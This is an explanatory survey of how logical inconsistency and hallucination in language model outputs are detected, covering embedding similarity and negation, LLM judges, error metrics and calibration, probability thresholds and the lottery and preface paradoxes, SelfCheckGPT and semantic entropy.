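# Detecting logical inconsistency in language model outputs and the limits of language model judges

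## What logical consistency is and how language model outputs are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that sometimes contradicts itself. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) reports that a model, asked which river flows through Braunschweig, Germany, answered in a single sentence that it was the Oder and that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. The reply is grammatical and on topic, but even a reader who has never heard of Braunschweig can see that it cannot be true.

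A set of statements is logically inconsistent when no possible situation makes all of them true. Developers checking thousands of outputs for inconsistency mostly do not test for it directly. They use automatic evaluators that measure how similar two texts are, how probable an answer is, or how another language model rates it. These scores are related to consistency, but a text can score well on any of them and still contradict itself.

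### Claims, contradictions and truth

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "The Oder flows through Braunschweig." Questions and instructions are not claims. To check an answer for consistency, one picks out its claims and asks whether they could all be true together. *Other logical notions*, a textbook chapter from the Open Logic Project, calls this property "joint possibility". Sentences have it exactly when at least one case makes every one of them true. For example, Jane's only brother cannot be both shorter and taller than she is. He can be both shorter and younger, but logic alone cannot establish whether he is either.

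The definition covers any number of claims, so a set can be inconsistent even when every pair of its claims is consistent. It also follows that adding claims never makes an inconsistent set consistent. If a response contradicts itself in the first paragraph, another page of correct and helpful material could well raise its overall quality score, but the response would still be inconsistent.

Two conflicting claims can be contradictories or contraries. Exactly one of two contradictories is true, as with "she is sitting" and "she is not sitting". Contraries cannot both be true but can both be false. For example, a dog cannot be both black and white but may be neither (*Contradiction*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). The difference matters when correcting a text, because deleting one of two contraries may leave a false claim in place. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*,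 Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write pairs of sentences on the same subject and annotated the pairs that conflicted. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of the conflicting pairs.

Consistency is therefore a different property from truth. The river that runs through Braunschweig is in fact the Oker. "The Oker flows through Braunschweig" and "Braunschweig is in Germany" are consistent and true. If the Oder replaces the Oker, the pair is still consistent, but the first claim is false. The model's actual reply is inconsistent, although its second half is true. "Braunschweig's only river is the Oder" and "Braunschweig's only river is the Rhine" are inconsistent and both false. Contradictions are useful to find because the claims in an inconsistent set cannot all be true, so each contradiction shows that at least one claim is false without anyone having to look up the facts.

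Consistent labels can still be wrong, as *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) warns when describing a method that makes a model's labels for a statement and its negation consistent. For example, a model that labels a false statement true and its negation false is consistent, but both labels are wrong.

Writers sometimes take back what they have said, which makes ordinary text harder to check for consistency than textbook examples. In January 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had denied that 2027 was next year, given the date as January 15, 2026, concluded that next year would be 2027, and then stopped to correct itself. Taken as a set of sentences, the reply is inconsistent. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition that counts a contradiction only where the final answer keeps incompatible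 claims about the same thing, under the same conditions, without resolving the conflict. The reply would probably not count as a contradiction under this definition. The definition seems right for a reader's purposes, but a checker using it must first work out which claims have not been withdrawn by the end of the answer.

### Where a conflict can sit

A contradiction is easiest to see within a single response. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model solving 2x + 3 = 11. It correctly reaches 2x = 8, divides both sides by 2, and concludes that x = 3. Current models rarely contradict themselves like this, even on prompts that tend to provoke failures. Wang and colleagues tested 25 model configurations, each with and without a reasoning phase before the answer, on 2,415 prompts with images. On average, 2.74% of responses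 contained a contradiction. The rates for GPT-5.5 were 0.75% without the reasoning phase and 0.14% with it, and for Claude Opus 4.8 they were 1.18% and 0.44%. The tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B contradicted itself in more than a quarter of its responses either way. None of these rates reflect everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause failures, had a language model label the responses, and counted contradictions inside leaked reasoning as a different fault.

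A response can also conflict with its source. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model summarizes a passage saying that the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary puts the origin in the mountain ranges of central Africa. The summary is consistent on its own but contradicts the source. Benchmarks often use a broader category. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, count a response as faulty if the source contradicts it or doesn't support it. An unsupported claim may be a serious fault in a summary, but it is not a logical conflict, since the claim and the source could both be true.

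A model's answers to related questions can contradict each other even when each reads well on its own. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes how Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tested for such conflicts with 350 families of five questions, each made up of a base question and four rewordings, such as a double negation, whose correct answers follow from the base answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was "consistent" on only 60.3% of families.

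Gu and Chen call a family consistent only if all five answers are also correct, so a model that gave wrong but consistent answers would fail. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's failures were still real inconsistencies. It failed 39.7% of families but missed the base question in only 1.1%, so in at least 38.6% of families it answered the base question correctly but gave a conflicting answer to at least one rewording.

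Mündler and colleagues (2023) found self-contradictions in 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, but they produced each pair of sentences by asking the model to write a second version of one it had already written. The figure therefore measures how often the model contradicts itself between runs, not within a single text.

Finally, a judge's own verdicts can conflict. Suppose a language model that grades other models' answers gives answer A 80 points and answer B 70, but then picks B when it sees the two side by side. If the judge is assessing the same quality both times, at least one verdict is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing which answer is better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how often a judge's scores and side-by-side choices agree.

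### Embeddings, confidence scores and judges

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An embedding detector converts two texts, such as a response and its source, into embeddings and computes how close they are, usually as the cosine of the angle between them. If the similarity falls below a chosen threshold, the detector flags the response. BERTScore, a common metric of this kind, compares the texts word by word and combines the results. However, texts with similar meanings can still contradict each other. The two halves of the Braunschweig reply concern the same river and city and share most of their words, so their embeddings would probably lie close together.

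A confidence score is a system's own estimate of the probability that its answer or label is right. A developer can compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it generated, or ask the model for a percentage. Liu and colleagues study decision models, which don't write text but choose from a fixed list of labels and return a probability for each. If such a model puts the probability of a fault at *p*, its confidence in its verdict is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. A developer can use confidence scores as a detector by flagging whatever falls below a threshold. However, these scores usually apply to one answer at a time, while consistency is a property of a set of answers.

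A language model judge is a language model instructed to evaluate an output, an arrangement widely known as LLM-as-a-judge. Judges work in three formats. In scoring, the judge receives one response and returns a number. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that requests a single integer from 0 to 100 covering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. The prompt does not list consistency, so a contradiction can lower the score only through its effect on those qualities. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two responses and returns A, B or a tie. In labelling, the judge checks for one specified fault and returns a yes or no. Liu and colleagues' judges, for instance, label whether a response contains contradictions between its claims or reasoning steps. Labelling comes closest to a test of consistency because the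 prompt can ask about contradictions directly, though the judge may still answer wrongly.

Developers use these tools mainly because human evaluation is slower and more expensive. According to rough figures that *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) collects from earlier studies, evaluating 1,000 items costs over $1,000 and takes days with human raters, costs $10 to $50 and takes hours with a language model judge, and costs about ten cents and takes minutes with BERTScore. In the same figures, the correlation with human ratings is 0.70 to 0.85 for judges and 0.40 to 0.60 for BERTScore. These ratings measure general quality, so a high correlation is little evidence that a tool can detect contradictions.

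Prices have since dropped further. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol checked 1,646 texts for logical inconsistency for $4.48, at about 2.2 seconds each. The decision model pplx checked the same texts for under three cents, at 0.28 seconds each, but was less accurate.

Judges are also attractive because they need no reference answers. Comparing an output with a known correct answer takes almost no effort, but someone has to write that answer first, and nobody has written one for most of what people ask chatbots. A judge needs only a description of what to look for, which a developer can change in a minute.

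### Counting a detector's errors

We measure how well a detector works by counting its mistakes, and the result depends heavily on how we count them. For example, a hypothetical detector might check 1,000 responses, 50 of which contain a contradiction.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory responses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Consistent responses | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The 95 consistent responses that the detector flagged are false positives, which gives a false positive rate of 95 out of 950, or 10%. The 10 contradictory responses that it missed are false negatives, which gives a false negative rate of 10 out of 50, or 20%. Plain accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, which is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%.

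A detector that never flags anything would correctly classify all 950 consistent responses and miss all 50 contradictory ones. Its accuracy would still be 95%, which is higher than that of the detector in the table.

Balanced accuracy corrects for the rarity of faults by averaging the share of faulty items labelled correctly and the share of sound items labelled correctly. The detector in the table gets (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. The detector that never flags anything gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

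Accuracy can also mislead when most of the test items are faulty. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tested the small model Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements, of which 68 were contradictions, paradoxes or unresolved puzzles and 17 were coherent. When the labels were reduced to coherent or incoherent, the model was right 82.4% of the time, but calling every statement incoherent would have scored 80%. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.67, because it recognized 92.6% of the incoherent statements but just 41.2% of the coherent ones.

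Balanced accuracy can also hide differences in the kinds of errors judges make. When Liu and colleagues tested judges on conflicts with a source, the decision model pplx and the larger gpt-6-sol tied at about 82.7%. However, pplx had a false positive rate of 3.2% and a false negative rate of 31.5%, while the rates for gpt-6-sol were 28.8% and 5.9%. If those rates carried over to the 1,000 responses above, pplx would catch about 34 of the 50 faulty ones and raise about 30 false alarms, while gpt-6-sol would catch about 47 and raise about 274 false alarms. Someone screening medical summaries would choose a different judge from someone filtering training data, but the tied scores don't show which judge suits which task.

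Confidence scores are calibrated when answers given confidence *q* are right in a share *q* of cases. For example, if a judge returns 200 verdicts at 90% confidence and 180 are right, those scores are calibrated. If only 140 are right, the judge is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and the share of its verdicts that were right, giving larger bins more weight.

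A low calibration error does not make a detector useful either. Suppose the detector that never flags anything attaches 95% confidence to each of its 1,000 verdicts. It is right 95% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Liu and colleagues therefore also report how often a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones. This detector scores 0.5 because all its verdicts have the same confidence.

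## Embedding detectors tested on real hallucinations

Embedding detectors take little enough compute to run on every response, and developers are still building new ones. They are a form of anomaly detection. They work if faithful responses are close to the source in embedding space and hallucinations, meaning responses that the source contradicts or doesn't support, are farther from it.

### Cosine similarity and the word "not"

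To compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v*, one multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal, that is, at right angles.

Many detectors work sentence by sentence. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) describes one that finds the most similar source sentence for each sentence of the response, then averages the similarity scores. A low average suggests that the source doesn't support the response. However, a single unsupported sentence can have little effect on the average. If nine sentences score 0.9 and one scores 0.3, the response still gets 0.84.

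A more basic problem is that negating a sentence can barely change its embedding, as a toy example shows. Suppose the word vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and a sentence's embedding is the average of its word vectors. Take the nine-word sentence "This patient should take two aspirin tablets every morning" and add "not" after "should". Averaging doesn't affect the angle between the embeddings, so we can work with sums. The two sums have nine words in common, so their dot product is 9, and their lengths are √9 and √10. Their cosine similarity is therefore 9/√90, or about 0.95.

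The ten-word source "This patient should take two small aspirin tablets every morning" can be faithfully paraphrased as "This patient should swallow two little aspirin pills every morning". Seven of the ten words match, so the cosine is 7/10 = 0.7. This is much lower than the contradiction's score, so no threshold can accept the paraphrase while flagging the contradiction.

Also counting shared words makes this worse. *A Tool for Anonymized Clinical Knowledge Retrieval and Speaker Interaction Analysis* (November 2026) computes faithfulness as 0.6 times the highest embedding similarity plus 0.4 times the share of words the two texts have in common. With the toy vectors, the contradiction would score 0.93 and the paraphrase 0.64.

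### Negation in trained encoders

Real encoders, the models that produce embeddings, learn from large numbers of text pairs, take word order into account, and place "tablets" close to "pills". They still have trouble with negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". One encoder gave this sentence a similarity of 0.82 to its paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and 0.94 to its negation.

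Cao tested eight encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, using a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. The encoders placed that sentence nearer to its negation than to its paraphrase in about 23% of cases when the paraphrase was close, and in 52% when it was looser. This is much better than the toy model, which would almost always place the negation nearer, but a detector that makes this error in about 23% of cases can't serve as a test of consistency.

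Embeddings do seem to contain information about negation. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, and Cao gave more weight to the dimensions that had separated paraphrases from negations in training examples. On a harder test, where the encoder had to pick the true paraphrase out of three candidates containing negations and antonyms, this reweighting raised average accuracy from 59% to 75% with 1,000 training examples. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in the text encoders of models that match images with captions, adding "not" moved an embedding by about 31% of its length in a fairly consistent direction. For two embeddings of equal length, a shift of that size lowers ordinary cosine similarity only from 1 to 0.95.

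Newer encoders haven't clearly fixed this. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to edit documents so that they supported the opposite of one of their claims, which gave about 63,000 pairs, and then compared how well each version matched a search query. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, the encoders Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Jina v5 scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs. BM25, a decades-old method that matches words, did so in 84%. The queries describe topics and needn't favour either version, so a rate near 50% is not necessarily a mistake. But the encoders gave both versions almost the same score, with a median difference of about 0.01 or less, and this is the result that matters for detection.

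Negation also causes problems for detectors that don't use embeddings. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, built a dataset called NegHalu by having GPT-4o insert a single "not" into texts from existing benchmarks so that the correct label flipped. After automatic and manual checks, they kept 1,950 pairs and asked four small language models to label both versions. On question answering, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 55.3%. Across the three HaluEval tasks in the dataset, the number of faithful texts that the models correctly accepted fell by about 75% after negation, while the number of hallucinations they correctly flagged rose by 21%. The models had become more inclined to label any text containing "not" as a hallucination. Embedding detectors tend to make the opposite mistake of accepting negated texts, because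 a negated text still lies close to its source. The four models have at most 8 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to current large judges.

### The Semantic Illusion study

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested how many faithful responses a detector has to flag in order to catch nearly all hallucinations. The detector averages three scores, each of which should be higher for a hallucination:

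1. The embedding score is the cosine distance between the response and the closest sentence of the source.
2. The entailment score is 1 minus the probability, according to an entailment model, that the source supports the response.
3. The word score is the share of content words in the response that have little overlap with the source.

Sinha turns the average into a yes-or-no decision using conformal prediction, a way of choosing a threshold with a guarantee. Suppose we have 99 known hallucinations and want to catch 95% of future ones. We sort the 99 scores, set the threshold at the fifth lowest, and flag every response that scores at or above it. If a new hallucination is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 5 in 100.

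Coverage is the share of hallucinations caught. The guarantee applies to coverage but doesn't limit false positives. If some hallucinations look very faithful, the threshold has to drop far enough to flag them, and it may then flag most faithful responses too.

This is what seems to have happened. The table gives the false positive rates at a coverage of about 95%.

| Benchmark | Origin of the hallucinations | False positive rate |
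|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped in from other documents | 0% |
| HaluEval | False answers written by ChatGPT | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Responses by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral | 88% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 50% |

A swapped answer is usually about a different topic, so the detector can identify it by its distance from the source. On HaluEval, the detector flagged every faithful response as a hallucination.

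Flagging 95% of responses at random would also catch 95% of hallucinations, with a false positive rate of 95%. The 88% false positive rate on RAGTruth is therefore only slightly better than guessing. It was measured on just 65 faithful responses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 94.5%. The 50% rate on WikiBio is much better than guessing, but it is also based on few faithful texts, because 92% of the texts in that dataset are hallucinated.

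Sinha also gave GPT-4o-mini 200 HaluEval examples and told it to answer only "faithful" or "hallucination". The judge had a false positive rate of 7%, which Sinha takes as proof that the task is solvable. However, it caught only 67% of the hallucinations, so it is unfair to compare its 7% with the detector's 100%, which was measured when the detector caught 95% of them. Sinha estimates that embeddings would have a false positive rate of about 78% at the judge's coverage. The judge is still far ahead, with a balanced accuracy of 80% against about 45%, but it also fails the safety standard that the embeddings failed, because it misses a third of the hallucinations.

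Sinha posted two versions of the paper, on December 17 and 18, 2025. The second obscures this point by listing the judge's 7% in a column of false positive rates at 95% coverage. The versions also give different prices for the judge. In the first, Sinha reports paying about two cents for 200 responses, or $0.10 per 1,000. The second gives that same price for the embedding and entailment detector but $15 per 1,000 for the judge, and calls the extra cost a "safety tax".

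### How far the results reach

On HaluEval, the detector did worse than guessing. Its false positive rate was 90.2% at 80.6% coverage and an estimated 78% at 67% coverage. A detector that couldn't tell faithful responses from hallucinated ones would flag equal shares of both. This one flagged a larger share of the faithful responses, which means that its scores contain information but rank the two groups in the wrong order.

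A mistake in the direction of the scores might explain this. The second version defines higher scores as more suspicious, but its printed rule flags responses at or below the threshold. On well-separated data, that rule would flag every faithful response. Sinha can't have applied it that way to the swapped answers, because the false positive rate there was 0%. The first version states that the direction reverses between WikiBio and HaluEval, but its mean scores run the same way on both. The paper doesn't show whether the reversal is in the data or in the analysis.

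Another possible explanation is the benchmark itself. Most of HaluEval consists of false answers written on request, although Sinha describes them as real hallucinations. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write two plausible but false answers to each question and then select the more plausible one. A false answer could be about five words longer than the right one, which may be as short as "Conservative". A longer answer can repeat more of the source and so be closer to it in embedding space. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone often predicts hallucinations as well as elaborate detectors do, and the length pattern also appears in HaluEval. RAGTruth and WikiBio are better evidence here because they contain errors that models made without being asked to, even though their samples of faithful text are small.

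*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result on HaluEval. Marín measured the similarity between answer and question instead of answer and source, and this score ranked a correct answer above a hallucinated one in about 94% of random pairs. This number also needs replication. With some encoders, the average cosine similarity between his correct and hallucinated answers was only about 0.1, although Li and colleagues describe the two as highly similar.

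In a more useful test, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, rather than asking a language model to write errors, and matched the lengths of the wrong and right answers. Similarity to the question now picked out the right answer in only 69% to 78% of pairs, where 50% is chance. The rate fell to 57% in fields where answers follow a template, such as programming, because a wrong description of an SQL command, for example, uses the same vocabulary as a right one. It rose to 88% for questions about how the world works, where the non-expert often borrowed terms from a neighbouring topic. All the wrong answers came from one person, so the exact rates may not generalize.

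These benchmarks test whether a response conflicts with a source, lacks support from it, or is false, not whether it contradicts itself. Embeddings would probably do even worse at finding contradictions within a response, because the distance between two sentences is not even a rough guide to whether they conflict. Contradictory sentences tend to lie close together, like the two halves of the Braunschweig reply, while consistent sentences on different topics lie far apart. A detector that flagged distant pairs would mostly find changes of subject. The judge's results also don't show how well it would find contradictions within a response, which is a different task and needs its own test.

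The hallucinations also came from GPT-3, Llama 2 and the original ChatGPT, which are several generations behind current models. Current models make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes may be harder to spot, so there is little reason to expect embeddings to do better today. But the specific rates were measured on errors that few people now encounter.

Sinha concludes that the failure reflects a "fundamental inability" of semantic features, which include entailment models as well as embeddings. The paper's own results don't support so strong a claim. In the first version, an ensemble of entailment models reached a false positive rate of 57%. That is still too high for most uses, but combining better models lowered the rate, so the limit is not fundamental.

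The second version's entailment scores on HaluEval also separate the groups fairly well. Faithful responses had an average support probability of 0.93. Hallucinated ones averaged 0.42, with most scores close to either 0 or 1. These averages imply that at most about 13% of faithful responses scored below 0.5, while probably more than half of the hallucinated ones did. The false positive rate reaches 100% only because catching 95% of hallucinations requires a threshold of about 0.999, which faithful responses also fail to reach. This is a serious failure for someone who needs to catch almost every hallucination, but the same score could be useful as an inexpensive first filter.

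Marín argues for a narrower limit. Training an encoder gives similar embeddings to texts that share vocabulary, topic and phrasing, whether or not they are true, so "Sydney" and "Canberra" have similar embeddings as answers to a question about Australia's capital. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that pairs true answers with common misconceptions, the false answer was more often the one closer to the question. Marín also tried a detector that learns the average direction from questions to verified answers and flags answers that depart from it. On questions it hadn't learned from, it performed at about chance. He calls the limit a working hypothesis because nobody has proved that it holds for every encoder trained this way.

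## Confidence scores and agreement between repeated answers

A confidence score should separate a claim from its negation better than an embedding does, because it estimates whether the claim is true rather than what it is about. If "The Oder flows through Braunschweig" gets a low score, its negation should get a high one. However, keeping only the claims that score above some threshold doesn't guarantee a consistent set, even when the scores are perfect.

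### The lottery paradox

Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. For each ticket, the claim that it will lose has a probability of 0.99. The claim that one ticket will win has a probability of 1. A developer who accepts every claim with a confidence of at least 0.95 will accept all 101 claims, but they can't all be true, because if every ticket loses, no ticket wins. The philosopher Henry Kyburg devised this paradox, using 1,000 tickets.

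The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 99 of the 100 claims scored 0.99 are true, and so is the single claim scored 1. Real judges may be much less well calibrated, but better calibration wouldn't solve the problem. A stricter threshold wouldn't either, because the same problem would arise with a larger lottery. With 1,000 tickets, for example, each claim "ticket *i* loses" has a probability of 0.999.

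Checking the claims in smaller groups doesn't help either, because any 100 of the 101 claims are consistent. If we drop "Ticket 7 loses", for example, the rest are all true when ticket 7 wins.

Some chatbot answers have the same structure as the lottery case. A troubleshooting assistant could rule out each part of a machine as the cause of a fault, with good reason each time, and still maintain that one of the parts is broken.

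### How many claims a threshold can cover

Thresholds do guarantee consistency for small sets of claims. Let *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ be the probabilities that each of *n* claims is false. The probability that at least one claim is false can't be more than the sum of these, because the sum counts every situation with a false claim at least once. Therefore

P(all *n* claims are true) ≥ 1 − (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ)

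If the probabilities of error add up to less than 1, the right-hand side is positive. All the claims can then be true together, so they are consistent. In the lottery, the probabilities of error add up to exactly 1 (100 × 0.01 + 0), so consistency is not guaranteed.

In 1975 Adams and Levine stated a closely related theorem about arguments. They define a claim's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Any inconsistent set of claims entails a contradiction, which has an uncertainty of 1, so the uncertainties in the set must add up to at least 1.

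A threshold of 0.95 allows each claim an error probability of up to 0.05, so it guarantees consistency for up to 19 claims. A larger set may still be consistent, but the threshold doesn't guarantee it. For example, in a fair lottery with 20 tickets and one winner, the claim that a given ticket loses has a probability of 0.95. If a report makes this claim about each of tickets 1 to 19, and also claims that one of those 19 tickets wins, all 20 claims have a probability of 0.95 but they cannot all be true. A threshold of 0.99 guarantees consistency for up to 99 claims, and a report with 300 claims would need a confidence above 0.9967 in every one.

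The guarantee also requires the probabilities to be coherent, that is, to obey the laws of probability. If a model gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.9 to its negation, the implied chances of error add up to only 0.2, yet the two claims conflict. Calibration doesn't rule this out, because developers measure it over a large pool of claims, and 90% of the claims scored 0.9 can be true even if the pool includes a few such pairs. A language model can produce incoherent scores even though betting at such odds can guarantee a loss.

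### The preface paradox

A careful person can still hold inconsistent beliefs. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every claim in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he writes in the preface that this one contains mistakes too. The preface and the claims in the book can't all be true, but each seems reasonable.

If the book makes 300 claims, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The preface's statement that the book contains at least one error is therefore about 95% likely to be true.

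Makinson tentatively concludes that each belief is rational but the whole set is not. He admits the unwelcome implication that the author would have to change his beliefs to make the set rational. Deleting the preface would make the book consistent, but only by removing a claim that is probably true.

A consistency checker would have the same problem with a chatbot that ended a long answer by saying that the answer contained at least one mistake. The usual disclaimer, that the answer *may* contain mistakes, doesn't conflict with the rest of the answer.

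### Checking an answer against other answers

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated answers differ. Developers control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. The answers should mostly agree on a fact if the model has learned it, and vary if the model is guessing.

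Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into a detector that needs neither a reference text nor access to the model's internal probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The model writes its main response at temperature 0, where it favours the most probable wording.
2. The model writes 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. A language model compares each sentence of the main response with each of the 20 samples and answers whether the sample supports the sentence.
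4. The sentence's score is the share of samples that don't support it.

If 14 of the 20 samples fail to support a sentence, that sentence scores 0.7. Another version replaces the language model in step 3 with an entailment model.

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, then labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand and found inaccuracies in 73% of them. Their main measure is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are actually inaccurate, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4%, compared with 87.5% for the best detector based on GPT-3's own word probabilities. These scores are high partly because most of the sentences were inaccurate, so even random flagging would score 73%. When the task was to pick out the accurate sentences instead, SelfCheckGPT scored 67%, the best probability detector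 54%, and random choice 27%.

Much of this does not require understanding the text. A version that only looked for the word in each sentence that was rarest across the samples scored 85.6%. The method also needs few samples. The correlation between its scores and human ratings of whole passages was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20.

SelfCheckGPT can give a sentence a high score even when no sample contradicts it. A sample can fail to support a sentence by leaving the subject out, so a true but minor detail in a biography may get a high score because few of the sampled biographies mention it. The entailment version has a similar problem because it ignores the neutral label and divides the probability of contradiction by the combined probability of contradiction and support. Suppose a sample doesn't mention a claim and the entailment model assigns 96% to neutral, 3% to contradiction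 and 1% to support. The sample then contributes 0.03/0.04 = 0.75 to the score, as if it probably contradicted the claim.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which also dates from 2023, measures how widely the answers to a question vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and sort them into clusters. An answer joins a cluster if it and the cluster's first member entail each other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore count as the same answer to a question about France's capital. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … are the shares of answers in each cluster, the entropy is

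*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Suppose the ten answers form clusters of 6, 3 and 1. Then *H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differed in meaning. This is the discrete version, whereas the standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

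The result is a score for the question as a whole. All ten answers in the example get the same 0.90, including those in the cluster of six and the one that matches no other, and the formula does not show which cluster is right.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, using versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They withheld the passages containing the answers because the models made too few mistakes when given the passages. They then measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance). The average over 30 combinations of model and task was 0.79. Three alternatives scored about 0.69 to 0.70, including ordinary entropy, which treats two wordings of the same answer as different.

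Measuring semantic entropy in longer texts takes more steps. For 21 biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into 150 claims, had GPT-4 write questions that each claim might answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. Semantic entropy again did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Two answers can differ in meaning without conflicting. Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. These answers are consistent, but the clustering separated them because the year doesn't entail the day, so the method wrongly flagged the question. For the biographies, the researchers used a looser rule that groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would merge the two dates.

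The method can also miss real contradictions. If all ten answers contained the same contradiction, they would probably form one cluster with an entropy of 0. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT compare one run of a model with another, so they don't test whether a single response is consistent.

Researchers continue to use and adapt semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (2026) and *HalluScan* (2026) both include it in their comparisons of detectors. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that entropy alone is unreliable because small changes to a model can shift the probabilities it assigns to answers. This objection applies mainly to the standard version of semantic entropy, because the discrete version only counts answers.

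*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims. An entailment model labels each of 25 resampled answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral, and the score is the entropy of the labels. This creates a new problem, because entropy doesn't depend on which label is most common. The score is 0.17 if 24 answers support the claim and one contradicts it, and also if 24 contradict it and one supports it. This score is low, so the claim doesn't look suspicious in either case.

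### Errors that repeat

*HalluScan* treats low entropy as a sign that an answer is grounded in fact. Farquhar and colleagues more cautiously aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They warn that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

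In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models repeat the same wrong answer. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples, at temperature 0.5, all mean the same as the original. If any sample differs in meaning, the error is inconsistent. They counted both kinds in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions.

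Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes. They may be on different questions from the smaller models' self-consistent errors. As models grow, some of these errors may disappear while errors that used to vary become consistent, since a more confident model repeats itself more. The largest of these models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

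Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on four of the models. The table shows how often each detector ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, averaged over the models and both sets of questions. A probe is a small neural network that predicts errors from the model's internal activations. Tan and colleagues trained theirs on one set of questions and tested it on the other.

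| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

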